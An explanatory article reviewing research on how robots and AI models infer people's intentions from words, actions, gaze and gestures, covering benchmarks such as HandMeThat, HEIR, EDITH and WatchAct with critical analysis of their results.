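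value of telling her = KL(her plan with the fact ‖ her plan without it) − cost of speaking

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are the same. Suppose she is looking for her mug and will try the table with probability 0.95 and the dishwasher with probability 0.05. If hearing where the mug is would swap those probabilities, the divergence is about 2.65. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 for speaking leaves a value of 2.15, so the robot tells her. If she is busy with her books and doesn't need the mug, the news wouldn't change her plan, so the divergence is 0, the value is −0.5, and the robot says nothing.

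GOMA uses the same rule to decide when to request information, but considers how the answer would change the robot's own plan. One weakness of the rule is that it measures how much a plan changes, not how much time the change saves. A fact that saves the person one step would get the same score as one that saves her a trip upstairs, if both changed her next move equally.

In 25 simulated household scenarios, a person and a GOMA assistant averaged 20 steps to finish, a 55.8% speedup over the person working alone. CoELA, an assistant that used a language model to decide what to say, reported only on its own part of the job and didn't mention objects it had seen that the person needed.

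GOMA also did best in a version of the cooking game Overcooked where neither player could see the other's room. Its total penalty for steps, messages and food going cold was 58, compared with 65 for an assistant that never spoke. An assistant that reported every finished step and regularly asked for updates did worse than the silent one, at 72.

Twelve people then tried the household assistants. They finished fastest with GOMA and rated it highest. They started ignoring an assistant that told them about objects at random, so its occasional useful messages no longer helped. GOMA can only talk about a limited set of facts, such as where objects are, and Ying and colleagues didn't test it on a real robot.

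### The cost of modelling beliefs

Every belief the robot adds to its model multiplies the possibilities it has to consider. If ten objects could each be in any of 20 places, the person might believe any of 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, arrangements. Considering two possible goals doubles that number. Considering every arrangement the person might think the robot believes multiplies the total by 10 trillion again.

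Kolb and colleagues' second map and MindClaw's belief table avoid this by storing a single location for each object the person knows about. That takes little computation, but the robot can't represent a 50% chance that she knows about the hidden mug. GOMA allows for uncertainty. It keeps the search manageable by sampling a limited number of possible beliefs and communicating only about facts that would change someone's plan.

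If the mug is the only object that matters, the robot has 40 combinations to consider: 20 places the person might think the mug is, times two possible goals. But the robot has to infer her goal to know which objects matter. If it is sure she is only boxing books, it may ignore where she thinks the mug is until she goes looking for it.

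## Should a model work out the intention before it chooses an action?

An inverse planner is programmed to estimate what a person wants before it picks an action. With enough examples, a neural network could learn to go straight from the room, the woman's actions and her words to "move to the sofa", without identifying which object she wants. Its designers can also train it to name the object first and then work out how to fetch it.

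Wan and colleagues compared working out the intention first with choosing an action directly on HandMeThat, their earlier set of simulated household tasks. Models did better when they named the object before choosing an action, but much of the benefit came from extra labels in the training data. The simulated person also has habits that real people probably don't share.

### A household made of text

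In HandMeThat, a simulated person works towards a hidden goal for about 15 steps, then stops and asks the robot for help. An average room holds 230 objects in 110 categories, so even a fairly specific request can fit several of them. The robot sees no pictures. It reads a written list of what is where and replies with short commands such as "open the cabinet".

A program generates each episode in five steps:

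1. It scatters objects around the room, keeping them in plausible places.
2. It picks a goal from a set of templates based on BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of everyday household tasks. The template for boxing books leaves the kind of paper product open, and the program fills it in with books or newspapers, for example.
3. It finds an efficient plan for the goal and lets the person carry out part of it.
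4. It decides what she will ask for.
5. It chooses her words.

In the fourth step, the program favours requests that would save her a lot of work and are easy to specify:

P(*m* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(3 × steps saved − 1.5 × complexity)

As before, *m* is her intention, *s* is the state of the room and *g* is her goal. If two requests are equally complex, the one that saves her one more step is about 20 times as likely as the other. Each extra point of complexity makes a request about 4.5 times less likely.

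The program interprets the words with the Rational Speech Acts model, but the speaker and listener reason about each other for ten rounds instead of one. The speaker can leave out any detail, and at the extreme says only "Give me that."

Wan and colleagues sort the episodes into four levels by what a listener would need to identify the right object. In the table below, A(*u*) is the set of robot actions that fit her words, A(*g*) is the set that would help with her goal, and A(*m*) is the set that would give her what she has in mind. A(*r*) is the set that remains when a listener who knows her goal also considers why she chose those words.

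| Level | What the robot needs | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | her words | A(*m*) = A(*u*) | She asks for "the book on the sofa", and there is only one. |
| 2 | her words and her goal | A(*m*) = A(*u*) ∩ A(*g*) | She is boxing only books and asks for "that from the sofa", where there is a book and a coat. |
| 3 | her words, her goal and her reasons for choosing those words | A(*m*) = A(*r*) | She is packing both books and the coat, and makes the same request. |
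| 4 | something it doesn't have | A(*m*) is only part of A(*r*) | She needs one more fruit for a picnic. Any fruit would do for the goal, but she wants an apple. |

The first version had 10,000 episodes and 69 goal templates, and some of its requests were impossible to interpret. Someone packing a picnic might have handled only fruit before asking for a drink, so the robot couldn't tell whether she wanted milk or juice. Version 2 tries to stop the person at points where her earlier actions indicate which part of the goal she wants help with. It has 116,146 episodes, about two thirds of them at level 2. It is narrower, with 25 goal templates that only involve moving things, and the person always asks the robot to bring something.

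### Name the object, then fetch it

The method that Wan and colleagues tested is called FISER, short for Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning. The "social" part works out what the person wants, and the "embodied" part plans how to do it. For the sofa request, it would work like this:

1. The network reads four inputs: the contents of the room, the woman's past actions, her request, and the results of anything the robot has already done.
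2. In an optional step, it predicts which part of her goal the request serves, in a four-part code such as "all, book, inside, box". This prediction replaces her past actions in the later layers of the network.
3. It predicts her intention as one specific object, the book on the sofa. This replaces her words.
4. It predicts the robot's next action, such as moving to the sofa, and continues until the robot has handed her the book.

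The comparison model is a plain Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It gets the same inputs but goes straight to the last step. Both networks are tiny by current standards, with about 5 million adjustable numbers, and Wan and colleagues trained them from scratch.

The original benchmark gave the robot up to 40 steps, so it could succeed by trying one object after another. In the FISER tests, the robot had only one attempt, though it could see every object in the room. The table shows the percentage success rates on version 2.

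| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Same-kind rule | 100 | 64 | 39 | 29 |
| Plain Transformer | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Transformer with FISER | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Transformer with FISER and the goal step | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a list of goals and an example | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
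| GPT-4 Turbo with the list, example and FISER | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |

FISER improved the Transformer's results at every level. The gains were largest at levels 2 and 3, where the request is ambiguous but the robot has some evidence about what the person means.

The same-kind rule is a useful check on these figures. It picks an object that fits the request and is of the same kind as those the person has been handling. The rule beat the plain Transformer at the first three levels, although it had some unfair help from a ready-made planner and from receiving the request as a logical formula. Even so, its scores suggest that a robot can solve many of these tasks by assuming that someone who has just moved a book wants another book. The rule succeeded only 28% of the time at level 2 in version 1, so the changes in version 2 made that assumption much more reliable.

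### When predicting the goal hurts

The optional goal step raised success by about 8 percentage points at level 4 but lowered it by 17 at level 1. A level 1 request is already clear, so the robot doesn't need to know the goal. Wan and colleagues suggest that predicting it anyway leaves the network less capacity for planning.

Mistakes about the goal may also have led the network to choose the wrong object. At level 1, it predicted the relevant part of the goal correctly 74.4% of the time. Its accuracy in choosing the object fell from 93.4% without the goal step to 82.4% with it.

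Those mistakes may not be the whole explanation. In an experiment from the original benchmark, Wan and colleagues gave an older type of network the person's true goal. Its success rate on version 2 rose at levels 2 to 4 but fell from 30.4% to 26.0% at level 1. So even correct information about the goal can reduce success when the instruction alone is enough to act on.

Another weakness of this design is that each stage passes on only its best guess. Suppose the woman often packs clothes along with her books, so that after three books the robot gives "box the books" a probability of only 0.63. If it passes on that goal alone, it rules out the coat. The full calculation keeps both goals and leaves a 12% chance that she wants the coat. The robot would fetch the book either way, but only the full calculation includes the chance that this is the wrong choice.

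### Where the gain comes from

FISER differs from the plain Transformer in two ways. During training, it receives a label for each episode that identifies the object the person wanted. Wan and colleagues also trained its two parts separately, so the planner learned from true intentions and used predicted ones only during testing. To separate these two effects, they trained another version with the same labels but trained both parts together ("end to end").

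| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end, no intention labels | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| End to end, with intention labels | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| Separate parts, with intention labels | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |

At level 2, the labels raised success by 18.4 points, and training the parts separately added only 0.3 points. At level 1, the labels made the results slightly worse, but separate training raised success by 14.7 points. Both changes helped at level 3. The differences at level 4 are small enough that they could be due to variation between training runs.

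Wan and colleagues think separate training helps because planning and working out intentions require different internal representations, which interfere with each other when one network learns both. That is plausible, but some of the improvement could come from extra training, since the part that predicts intentions went through the training data 40 times and the end-to-end networks went through it 20 times.

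The plain model is trained without the intention labels. Its demonstrations show the robot eventually picking up the right object, but the model has to learn without labels that this object was the reason for moving to the sofa. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a network on labels for what the person wanted helps, but weaker evidence that the network has to identify the object before it acts. A fairer comparison would include a network that learns to predict the object as a side task but doesn't use that prediction to choose its actions.

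Labels for what a person wanted are harder to get when training a robot on data from real homes. HandMeThat can produce them automatically, because the program that writes each request has access to the person's goal. In a real home, somebody would have to ask the person afterwards, or infer the answer from whether she kept what the robot brought.

With separate training, FISER identified the right object 82.3% of the time at level 2 but completed only 74.0% of the tasks. At level 3, those figures were 76.5% and 52.3%. Planning errors probably don't explain the large gap at level 3, since the same planner did well at level 1. A likelier explanation is that the accuracy figures cover every step of an episode, including steps after the robot has picked up the object, when the answer is obvious. The success rates are a better guide to how often the robot understood the request.

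### A radish for the soup

GPT-4 Turbo did badly even with FISER, which in its case was a prompt that asked which object the person wanted before asking for the robot's actions. Adding a question about her overall goal made little difference. Wan and colleagues examined its failures at level 2 and found three main types:

- **Planning errors (36%):** it went to the wrong place, skipped a step or tried something impossible.
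- **Wrong intentions (31%):** it made a sensible guess that didn't match what the simulated person wanted.
- **Redundant help (23%):** it handed her something that was already in the right place, or that she had just been handling.

The planning errors have little to do with ambiguity. They affected about a fifth of all the model's attempts at level 2, and it failed about as often on the unambiguous requests at level 1. The redundant help looks more like a failure to use the woman's actions as evidence. In the boxing example, it would mean taking a book out of the box and offering it to her just after she had packed it.

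The wrong intentions are harder to judge. In one case, the person was dealing with soup, so GPT-4 Turbo fetched a radish because "radish is a component of some soups". HandMeThat marked this as wrong because none of its goals connects radishes with soup. The prompt listed all 25 goals, so the model had the information to avoid the mistake. But a robot in a real kitchen has no such list, and fetching a radish for someone making soup is a plausible guess.

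Irrelevant objects also made the task harder. When Wan and colleagues used the true goal to remove them from the room, GPT-4 Turbo's success rose to just under 85%, but it fell steeply as they put the objects back. The model could often reason about a short list of candidates but had trouble finding them in a long description.

The gain from the FISER prompt is also hard to interpret. With the same list of goals and a worked example, it raised success at level 2 from 25% to 36%, though success at level 1 fell from 82% to 80%. But the FISER prompt also told the model to think step by step, and the simpler prompt didn't. The improvement might have come from writing out any reasoning before answering, rather than from reasoning about the person's intention.

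GPT-4 Turbo is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. Newer models usually reason before they answer, and many would probably consider the person's goal without a special prompt. An added question can even make performance worse, as it did in Guo and colleagues' version of the director task.

*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) also uses HandMeThat, to compare FISER with a method that enriches the request instead of reasoning through it in stages. It uses 400 episodes, four for each combination of goal template and level. This sample is fairer than the original, in which level 2 contains many episodes with relatively simple goals, and a network could raise its score by learning a few common goals well.

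### Better than people at the impossible level

The trained network with FISER beat people at levels 3 and 4. At level 4, by definition, even a listener who knows the goal and reasons perfectly about the words can't be sure which object the person wants, so a high score there must depend on something else.

The plain Transformer did worse than people at each of the first three levels but beat them at level 4, by 38.3% to 30%. If it were better at understanding requests, it should also have done better on the ones people could understand. More likely, it learned patterns in how the program generates episodes. It trained on 104,495 of them, while the human participants got only an introduction to the rooms, objects and tasks.

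Wan and colleagues describe this more favourably, as learning a strong prior over what people are likely to want. A robot that has lived with someone for a year should have such a prior, because it is useful to know, for example, that she likes apples. But the prior in these tests describes the preferences of a piece of software, and a robot that learned it would have no reason to expect the same preferences from a real person.

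The human scores are also rough. Wan and colleagues collected 25 human attempts per level on version 1. They don't give the number for version 2, but all four scores are multiples of ten, so there may have been as few as ten. With ten attempts, a person whose true success rate matched FISER's 52% at level 3 would score 40% or less about one time in three. On version 1, people scored higher than FISER at level 3 (36% to 28%), although FISER's score comes from a selected part of the data. FISER scored much higher at level 4 (41% to 16%).

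People also had trouble at level 3 because the simulated person assumes that her listener already knows her goal. She may therefore leave out details that the robot needs if it is still unsure. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some level 3 requests impossible to resolve. They would have preferred a speaker who considers what the listener could have inferred from her actions, but the number of possible goals made that calculation impractical.

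Real speakers often make the same assumption, but they can also adjust their wording to the listener, which HandMeThat's speaker never does. The woman boxing books, for example, could notice that the robot has only just come into the room and say "the book" instead of "that".

She also economises on words in an odd way. The benchmark's full cost scale assigns 3 to an exact noun such as "apple", 2 to "fruit", and only 1 to "food", a colour or a location, so phrases like "the dusty one" score low. In one episode, she puts a document in a box and then asks for "the dusty one", meaning a dusty document. Most people would probably say "the document" or point.

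The sofa example depends heavily on the cost of nouns. When every descriptor cost 1, the robot gave the sofa book a probability of 0.66 after hearing "from the sofa". If "coat" and "book" each cost 3, the probability falls to 0.51. The woman would then avoid naming either object, so the robot could infer almost nothing from her not saying "coat". A network trained on HandMeThat learns from a speaker with these unusual costs and could draw the wrong conclusions from how real people talk.

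### Goals from logical rules

Other systems that infer a goal first also do best where requests are ambiguous. The robot in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) learns rules that connect actions to goals. One rule might be that someone who walks into the bedroom, switches on the television and sits on the sofa wants to watch television. Each rule has a weight, and a goal becomes more probable as the total weight of the rules supporting it increases. The robot picks the most probable goal, then chooses an action that serves it.

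They tested it on the first version of HandMeThat, in a setting where the robot sees only what is at its current location and can take up to 40 steps. The human scores in the table come from Wan and colleagues.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained network | 25.5% | 10.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Logical rules | 27.7% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| People | 76% | 52% | 20% | 8% |

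The rules hardly helped with clear requests but raised success by 14 to 17 points at the other levels, as one would expect if the benefit comes from inferring the goal. The robot's low score at level 1 suggests that finding and moving objects was still its main difficulty. But it also scored higher than people at level 4, so it may have learned some patterns specific to the simulator.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of inferring the goal, because the two methods also differ in their training and their representation of the room. The rules depend on a hand-built vocabulary of properties and relations, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. FISER relies less on hand-built vocabulary, but its goal step still uses a fixed one, and its object prediction needs a list of everything in the room.

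Wan and colleagues report much higher scores for FISER on part of the same version, including 89.7% at level 1 and 63.0% at level 2. They argue that the comparison is fair, partly because the rule-based system had access to every object during training. But FISER's robot could also see the whole room during the test, and it only handled requests to bring something, for goals it had practised. Its higher scores therefore reflect easier conditions as well as a different method.

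### From text to robot arms

In HandMeThat, "pick up book 2" always works if the robot is in the right place. A real robot has to turn a choice of object into movements. Many now do this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and produces the movements directly. Most VLAs learn from explicit instructions, so their training rarely requires them to infer what somebody meant.

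*IntentionVLA* (2025) adds that practice in two stages. The model first trains on examples that combine a person's intention, the location of the relevant object and some short reasoning. It then learns to guide the robot's movements with its own short reasoning. On indirect instructions, its success rate was 28% higher than ECoT's, another model that writes out its reasoning before acting. Since both models reason first, the advantage must come from something else, such as what they learned to reason about.

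IntentionVLA's success rate was also 18% higher than that of π0, a widely used VLA, on direct instructions. Those instructions leave no intention to infer, so part of the benefit probably comes from better training in general. Similarly, FISER's gain at level 1 came from how Wan and colleagues trained the network, not from the intention labels.

An explicit target can also help after the robot has worked out what the person wants. According to *HINT* (2026), VLAs often overlook changes in the instruction because they receive a constant stream of images but only a few words. The robot may then reach for whatever it usually picks up in similar scenes. If it has often picked up coats from sofas, it might take the coat even when asked for the book.

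HINT deals with this by marking the target visually. A reasoning model selects the object the robot should act on, and a tracker follows it through the camera images so that the movement model always has its location. In three long tasks, this substantially improved the choice of target and the success rate, including when instructions combined familiar elements in new ways. This is evidence for giving the movement model an explicit target, whether that comes from reasoning about the person or from a perfectly clear command.

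These systems also differ in how often they infer the person's intention. FISER runs its network again for each action, HINT repeats its reasoning whenever the robot moves from one kind of manipulation to the next, and *HEIR* (2026) runs a separate intention model once, before the robot starts. Inferring the intention once saves computation and keeps the robot from switching back and forth. But if the woman fetches the sofa book herself while the robot is crossing the room, a robot that inferred her intention only at the start will still go to the sofa to look for it.

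## How well do current models and robots read intent from what people do?

A robot in a real living room, unlike the one in HandMeThat, has to work out from camera images what a person has been doing and where she is looking or pointing. Researchers have recently begun to test this with real people. Some run the same model with and without a cue, such as pointing, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the cue helps. Others report only an overall score, which also depends on how well the system plans and the robot moves.

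### Vague words without any other cue

Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, measured how much vague references lower a planner's performance when it has to rely on conversation. They started with simulated household tasks that a small language model using SayCan's method could already complete from a clear instruction. A language model then wrote a conversation leading up to each request and replaced clear names with vague ones, so a potato might become "the heated one".

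The 2,700 examples cover nine levels of difficulty. In the easiest, both the request and the conversation name the object. In harder ones, the request is vague but the conversation still names the object, or almost every mention is vague. Some conversations contain misleading names, such as a Mrs. Rose in a home with a rose in it, or lack helpful details.

Vague references lowered the planners' success rates by 7.4% to 36.9%. Most failures happened because the planner overlooked the right object, for example by using a plate instead of the potato. Yet the models could work out what "the heated one" meant when explicitly prompted to. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by having the model rewrite the request in clear words before planning, similar to how FISER names the object first.

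Because the task stays the same while the wording changes, this is good evidence that vague wording causes failures. But the planners used small language models, which are common on robots and much weaker than the best ones. The missing information was also in the conversation or scene description, so the test doesn't show whether a model can infer it from watching someone.

### Adding what the person sees

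*HEIR*, published in November 2026, tests that more directly. Seventeen participants wore glasses with a camera, a microphone and an eye tracker while they asked a two-armed mobile robot for help with everyday jobs, such as fetching cleaning supplies or putting away a stapler. They phrased the requests in their own words. An operator who could see the whole room controlled the robot remotely. The 300 sessions contain 1,836 requests and total about 39 hours.

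The researchers kept 60 sessions for testing. For each request, a model had to name the objects the person wanted, say where they were and where they should go, and outline the robot's plan. The table shows how often four models gave the right location for a requested object. None was trained on the dataset.

| Input | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
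| Words only | 20.5% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 30.4% |
| Words and robot's view | 54.9% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| Words and both views | 71.1% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 56.2% |
| The same, with a mark at the centre of the person's view | 71.4% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 57.0% |
| The same, with a mark where the person is looking | 77.7% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 58.8% |

The last two rows give the clearest measure of how much gaze data helps. People often turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so the centre of the image is already a fair guess at their gaze. Marking the measured gaze point instead raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points for Gemma and by between 1.8 and 9.2 points for the other models. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 381 object locations, which would mean that Gemma got 24 more right.

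The larger gains higher up the table are harder to interpret. A model given no images has little information about where an object is, however well it interprets the request. Similarly, Gemma's 16-point gain from the person's view comes partly from objects that weren't visible to the robot's cameras, not only from better evidence about what the person wanted.

Adding the person's view also made all four models slightly worse at identifying the objects and judging whether the robot could see them. Gemma's score, for example, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 out of 100. The models may have confused the person's view with the robot's, much as some models confused their own view with the director's in the director task.

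Gaze probably helps more in these recordings than it would in most homes, because the researchers had participants look towards the relevant objects and places when they made a request. Someone carrying an armful of books may instead be watching where she puts her feet. All the sessions also took place in one staged room.

Knowing about earlier requests helped a little. When Gemma received its own interpretations of the earlier requests in a session, its location accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.3%, and the share of plans it got exactly right rose from 76.2% to 81.1%. With a perfect record of those requests, it reached 80.3% and 82.7%. But Muse-Glimmer and InternVL planned slightly worse when they relied on their own earlier interpretations, presumably because they carried mistakes forward.

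Small differences in the plan scores don't mean much, though. Muse-Glimmer got 43.8% of plans right in one run and 48.4% in another, even though only the wording of a short header in the prompt had changed. The history in this test also consists of earlier requests, so the test doesn't measure how much a model would learn from seeing three books go into a box.

### What a glance is worth

The same calculation can include the woman's glance, along with the packed books and her choice of words. Suppose that when she asks for something from the sofa, she looks at the object she wants 70% of the time, at the other object on the sofa 10% of the time, and elsewhere the rest of the time. With these made-up numbers, a glance at the book multiplies the odds that she wants it by seven. The table shows the probability that she wants the sofa book.

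| What else the robot knows | Gaze not measured | She looks at the book | She looks at the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her words and word choice | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Her words, word choice and past actions | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

If the robot has just come in, it brings whichever object she glances at. If it has watched her pack, it already expects her to want the book, and a glance at the coat makes it less sure but doesn't change its choice. She might have looked at the coat for many reasons, such as wondering whose it is.

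The calculation assumes that the robot can tell what she is looking at, which is difficult from across a room. In *ActionLens* (2026), a video test published in September, most models were close to random at detecting gaze, while people scored 89.6%. The glasses avoid this problem because they measure the eyes directly, and software can then draw the result on the image. A robot without access to such glasses would have to treat gaze as much weaker evidence than the 70% and 10% above imply.

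### From a glance to a movement

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EDITH*, used similar glasses to control a real robot as the person spoke. Their system works in four steps:

1. The glasses send the robot first-person video, the wearer's gaze and her speech.
2. At regular intervals, a vision-language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) receives the latest stretch of video, with the gaze marked on it and the words added as captions.
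3. For each thing the person wants, the model writes a specific instruction and picks the video frame that best shows the target, such as the moment when she points at it.
4. The instruction and the frame join a queue, and a version of the VLA π0.5 carries out each item in turn.

Saving a frame lets the person look away after asking. A simpler version sent the VLA the current view instead of choosing a frame to save. It helped a little when people kept staring at a muffin until the robot picked it up, but less when they glanced at a tool and went back to work.

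The VLA also had to learn to use both the instruction and the frame, since either one alone was often enough during training. Lee and colleagues blanked out the frame in a third of the training examples and replaced the instruction with something like "pick up this one" in another third.

Four people tested the robot on three tasks, with 48 trials per task. They pointed at three of six muffins, showed which tumblers should go in which baskets, or glanced at the tools they needed while assembling a stand. The robot completed 48.6% of trials on average, while two versions that relied on language and the robot's own cameras averaged below 7%. One of those versions used the same planning model and lacked only the first-person video and the saved frame, so the gap directly measures what they add.

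The gap is as large as it is in large part because of the tasks chosen. Nobody could tell from "Give me this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin" which three the speaker meant. A robot that guessed would pick the right three only one time in 20, even if it never dropped one. The experiment shows that the robot can use pointing and gaze when the words alone are not enough, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests require this.

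The camera's position also matters. When Lee and colleagues replaced the view from the glasses with the robot's view in the muffin task, success fell by 41.7 percentage points. The model still picked the moments when the person was pointing. The finger and the muffin line up from the person's viewpoint, but from the robot's side of the table the finger could have been pointing at any of several muffins. The change probably removed the gaze marks too, so the drop may not be entirely due to the angle.

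Performance also fell by 41.7 points when another version of the robot had only the written instruction, without the saved frame. The model often described the wrong muffin, and sometimes it described the right one in wording that wasn't in the VLA's training data. This is evidence that a robot can lose information by turning a gesture into words too early.

The timing of a glance matters as well. An earlier method, FAM-HRI, uses the point where the person's eyes rest while she says a word such as "this". But people tend to look at an object before they name it, so by the time they say "this", their eyes may already be on the next muffin. With that rule, the robot succeeded in 22.9% of muffin trials, and in only 12.5% when people also checked their phones between requests. When the vision-language model chose the frame instead, phone checks did not lower the robot's success rate.

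The woman by the box might likewise look at the book just before she speaks and turn back to her packing before she says "sofa". A robot that checks her gaze at the end of the sentence would find her looking at the box.

With pointing, the robot also beat a version that received complete instructions ("a strawberry muffin, a cherry muffin, and an Oreo muffin") and succeeded in only 38.9% of trials. But that version used a single network for the whole task instead of breaking it into steps, so some of the difference could come from the design rather than from the pointing.

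### Gestures and past actions on video

*WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tests what models can infer from an ordinary camera, which matters because most people won't wear special glasses to talk to a robot. The benchmark has 3,000 videos of people handling objects on a table, each paired with an instruction and a matching simulated scene. The model writes a plan using four types of action (pick, place, open and close), and a program checks whether the plan would achieve the goal.

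In 455 of the tasks, the model has to infer an unstated intention. The person may point at an object and then at a drawer to show that the object belongs there, or the instruction may contain an ambiguous reference that only the video can resolve. The table shows how often the plans were right.

| Planner | Gestures and hand motions | Ambiguous references | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
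| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0% | 43.1% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.1% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 6.2% | 17.3% | 12.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best combined score, but it did much worse with gestures than with ambiguous references. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash handled gestures better, but still far worse than people. All of these models are well behind the best current models, so the scores reflect the first half of 2026 and probably understate what a new robot could do.

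The benchmark also requires the whole plan to be right, and its plans average about four steps. If each of four steps independently has a 65% chance of being right, the plan succeeds only 18% of the time. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models missed four gestures out of five.

The models may also have missed some gestures because they received only one frame of video per second, and a quick pointing gesture can easily fall between frames. At four frames per second, GPT-5.4's score over the whole benchmark rose from 31.5% to 34.5%, so sparse sampling accounts for only a small part of its overall errors. The effect is probably largest for gestures, but Li and colleagues didn't report it separately for them.

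Point of view also caused errors. GPT-5.4's success fell by 11 to 20 points when the instruction described places relative to the person in the video ("on the human's left") rather than the camera. People made similar mistakes in the experiment with coloured blocks, but the people who tried these videos got nearly everything right.

The models weren't tested without the video, so these scores measure overall performance. They show that the models were poor at turning what a person did into a plan, but we can't tell how much the gestures helped. A model that scored 18% with the video might have scored almost nothing without it, or nearly the same.

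### Misunderstanding or clumsiness?

A robot that brings the coat may have misunderstood the request, or it may have reached for the book and missed. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the robot a perfect plan, as in the tests with the moving person.

Across all 14 types of task in *WatchAct*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were right 36.8% of the time. In simulation, π0.5 completed 16.3% of the tasks when following those plans and 21.5% when given perfect plans. Perfect understanding would therefore have raised success by only about 5 points, while carrying out Gemini's plans perfectly would have raised it by about 20. With perfect plans, π0.5 completed 47.1% of tasks when the objects and instructions resembled those in its training, but only 10.6% when they were new.

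A small test on a real robot arm showed the same pattern. With perfect plans, the robot succeeded in 44% of trials on familiar tasks and 8% on unfamiliar ones. With GPT-5.4's plans, it succeeded in 24% and 4%.

For the robot with the muffins, the vision-language model's mistakes seem to have caused more failures, on average, than the robot's movements did. Lee and colleagues tested this by having a person write the instructions and choose the frames instead of the model. The model often chose a frame slightly before or after the right moment, especially when people made several requests in quick succession.

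Training probably explains the difference. Lee and colleagues trained their robot on 80 to 120 demonstrations of each task, while Li and colleagues used versions of the VLAs that other researchers had trained on a different set of simulated tasks. As robots get better at moving, misread intentions will probably account for a growing share of their failures.

*HEIR* tested its full system on a real robot, which completed 5 of 27 requests (18.5%). In separate tests, the robot succeeded in 81% of trips across the room and 68% of attempts to pick up and place an object. If a request needs two of each and failures are independent, the robot would complete it only about 30% of the time, even if it always understood what the person wanted. The 18.5% is therefore very weak evidence of how well the robot reads intent.

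The researchers didn't repeat the 27 requests without gaze because, they said, people behave differently each time, which makes whole sessions hard to compare. They did try a few individual cases. In one, someone asked for "the doll" while the robot was facing away, and there were dolls on both the sofa and a cabinet. Without gaze, the model correctly chose the sofa in four of six attempts, but it chose the sofa consistently when gaze was included.

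A larger offline test measured whether better interpretations lead to better plans. A small planning model chose the right first step for 40% of requests when it had only the words and the robot's view. Adding another model's interpretation of the request raised this to 47% when the interpretation was based on the same two sources, and to 56% when it was also based on the person's view and gaze. A human annotator's interpretation raised it to 65%. The gain from 47% to 56% is good evidence that the person's view and gaze help the robot decide what to do, although it combines the effects of both.

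### Learning from where people look

Some systems use human gaze data only during training. In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 150 million frames of first-person video, many of which record where the camera wearer was looking. When the robot receives an instruction, the model predicts where a person doing that job would look, then uses that point to work out a movement.

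Li and colleagues tested whether the predicted point matters by replacing it with others in a fruit-collecting task. The robot succeeded 65% of the time with either its own prediction or a real person's gaze, 50% with a point chosen by a general vision-language model, 40% with no point and 25% with a random one. A random point was worse than none, so the robot was clearly using the information.

These figures are consistent with 20 trials per condition, so 65% and 40% would be 13 and 8 successes. In a separate test of picking up and placing objects, including some in new positions and scenes, the robot succeeded in 39 of 50 trials with the predicted point and 32 of 50 without it. Both results favour using gaze, but chance could explain part of either difference.

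Li and colleagues call the predicted point an intention, but it is a guess at where someone carrying out the instruction would look, not evidence about the person who gave it. If the woman asks for "that from the sofa", the model still has to use the words and the image to choose between the book and the coat. Its training may help the robot grasp the book more accurately, but the model doesn't take into account the three books in the box.

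*GazeAct* (2026) takes a similar approach and finds that gaze helps most when a task depends on small objects or exact points of contact. By contrast, *Gaze2Act* (2026) uses a person's live gaze both in training and while the robot is working, so the person can influence what the robot does by looking.

### Help without a request

A robot that understands someone's work well enough could help before being asked. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained VLAs to do this from about 100 demonstrations per task, in which a second person controlled the robot. The instruction was the same every time, so the robot had to decide what to do from its camera images.

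In one task, a person attached a seat and a back to a small chair, in either order. The robot had to notice which part she had started on and hand her the matching bolts and screwdriver. A model based on π0.5 completed all ten test runs, averaging 0.1 mistakes per run. A smaller model without general robot training completed only half of the runs, those in which the person used one particular order.

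Xu and colleagues didn't test the robot with the person hidden from view, so they didn't directly measure how much watching her helps. But the two orders provide indirect evidence. A robot that ignored her and always assumed the same order would fail in about half the runs, as the smaller model did. The π0.5 version did better, so it must have been using something it saw.

The choice was easy, though, because there were only two orders and a single image was enough to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues leave tasks that need longer memory for future work.

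Their robot had more trouble with timing, and sometimes held out the right tool before the person was ready for it. Like many VLAs, it plans a short sequence of movements at once, about a second and a half at the speed of the demonstrations. In the training data, a sequence that begins while the person is still working may end with the robot moving towards her, because she held out her hand partway through. The robot can't predict when she will do this, so it learns to sometimes set off while she is still busy.

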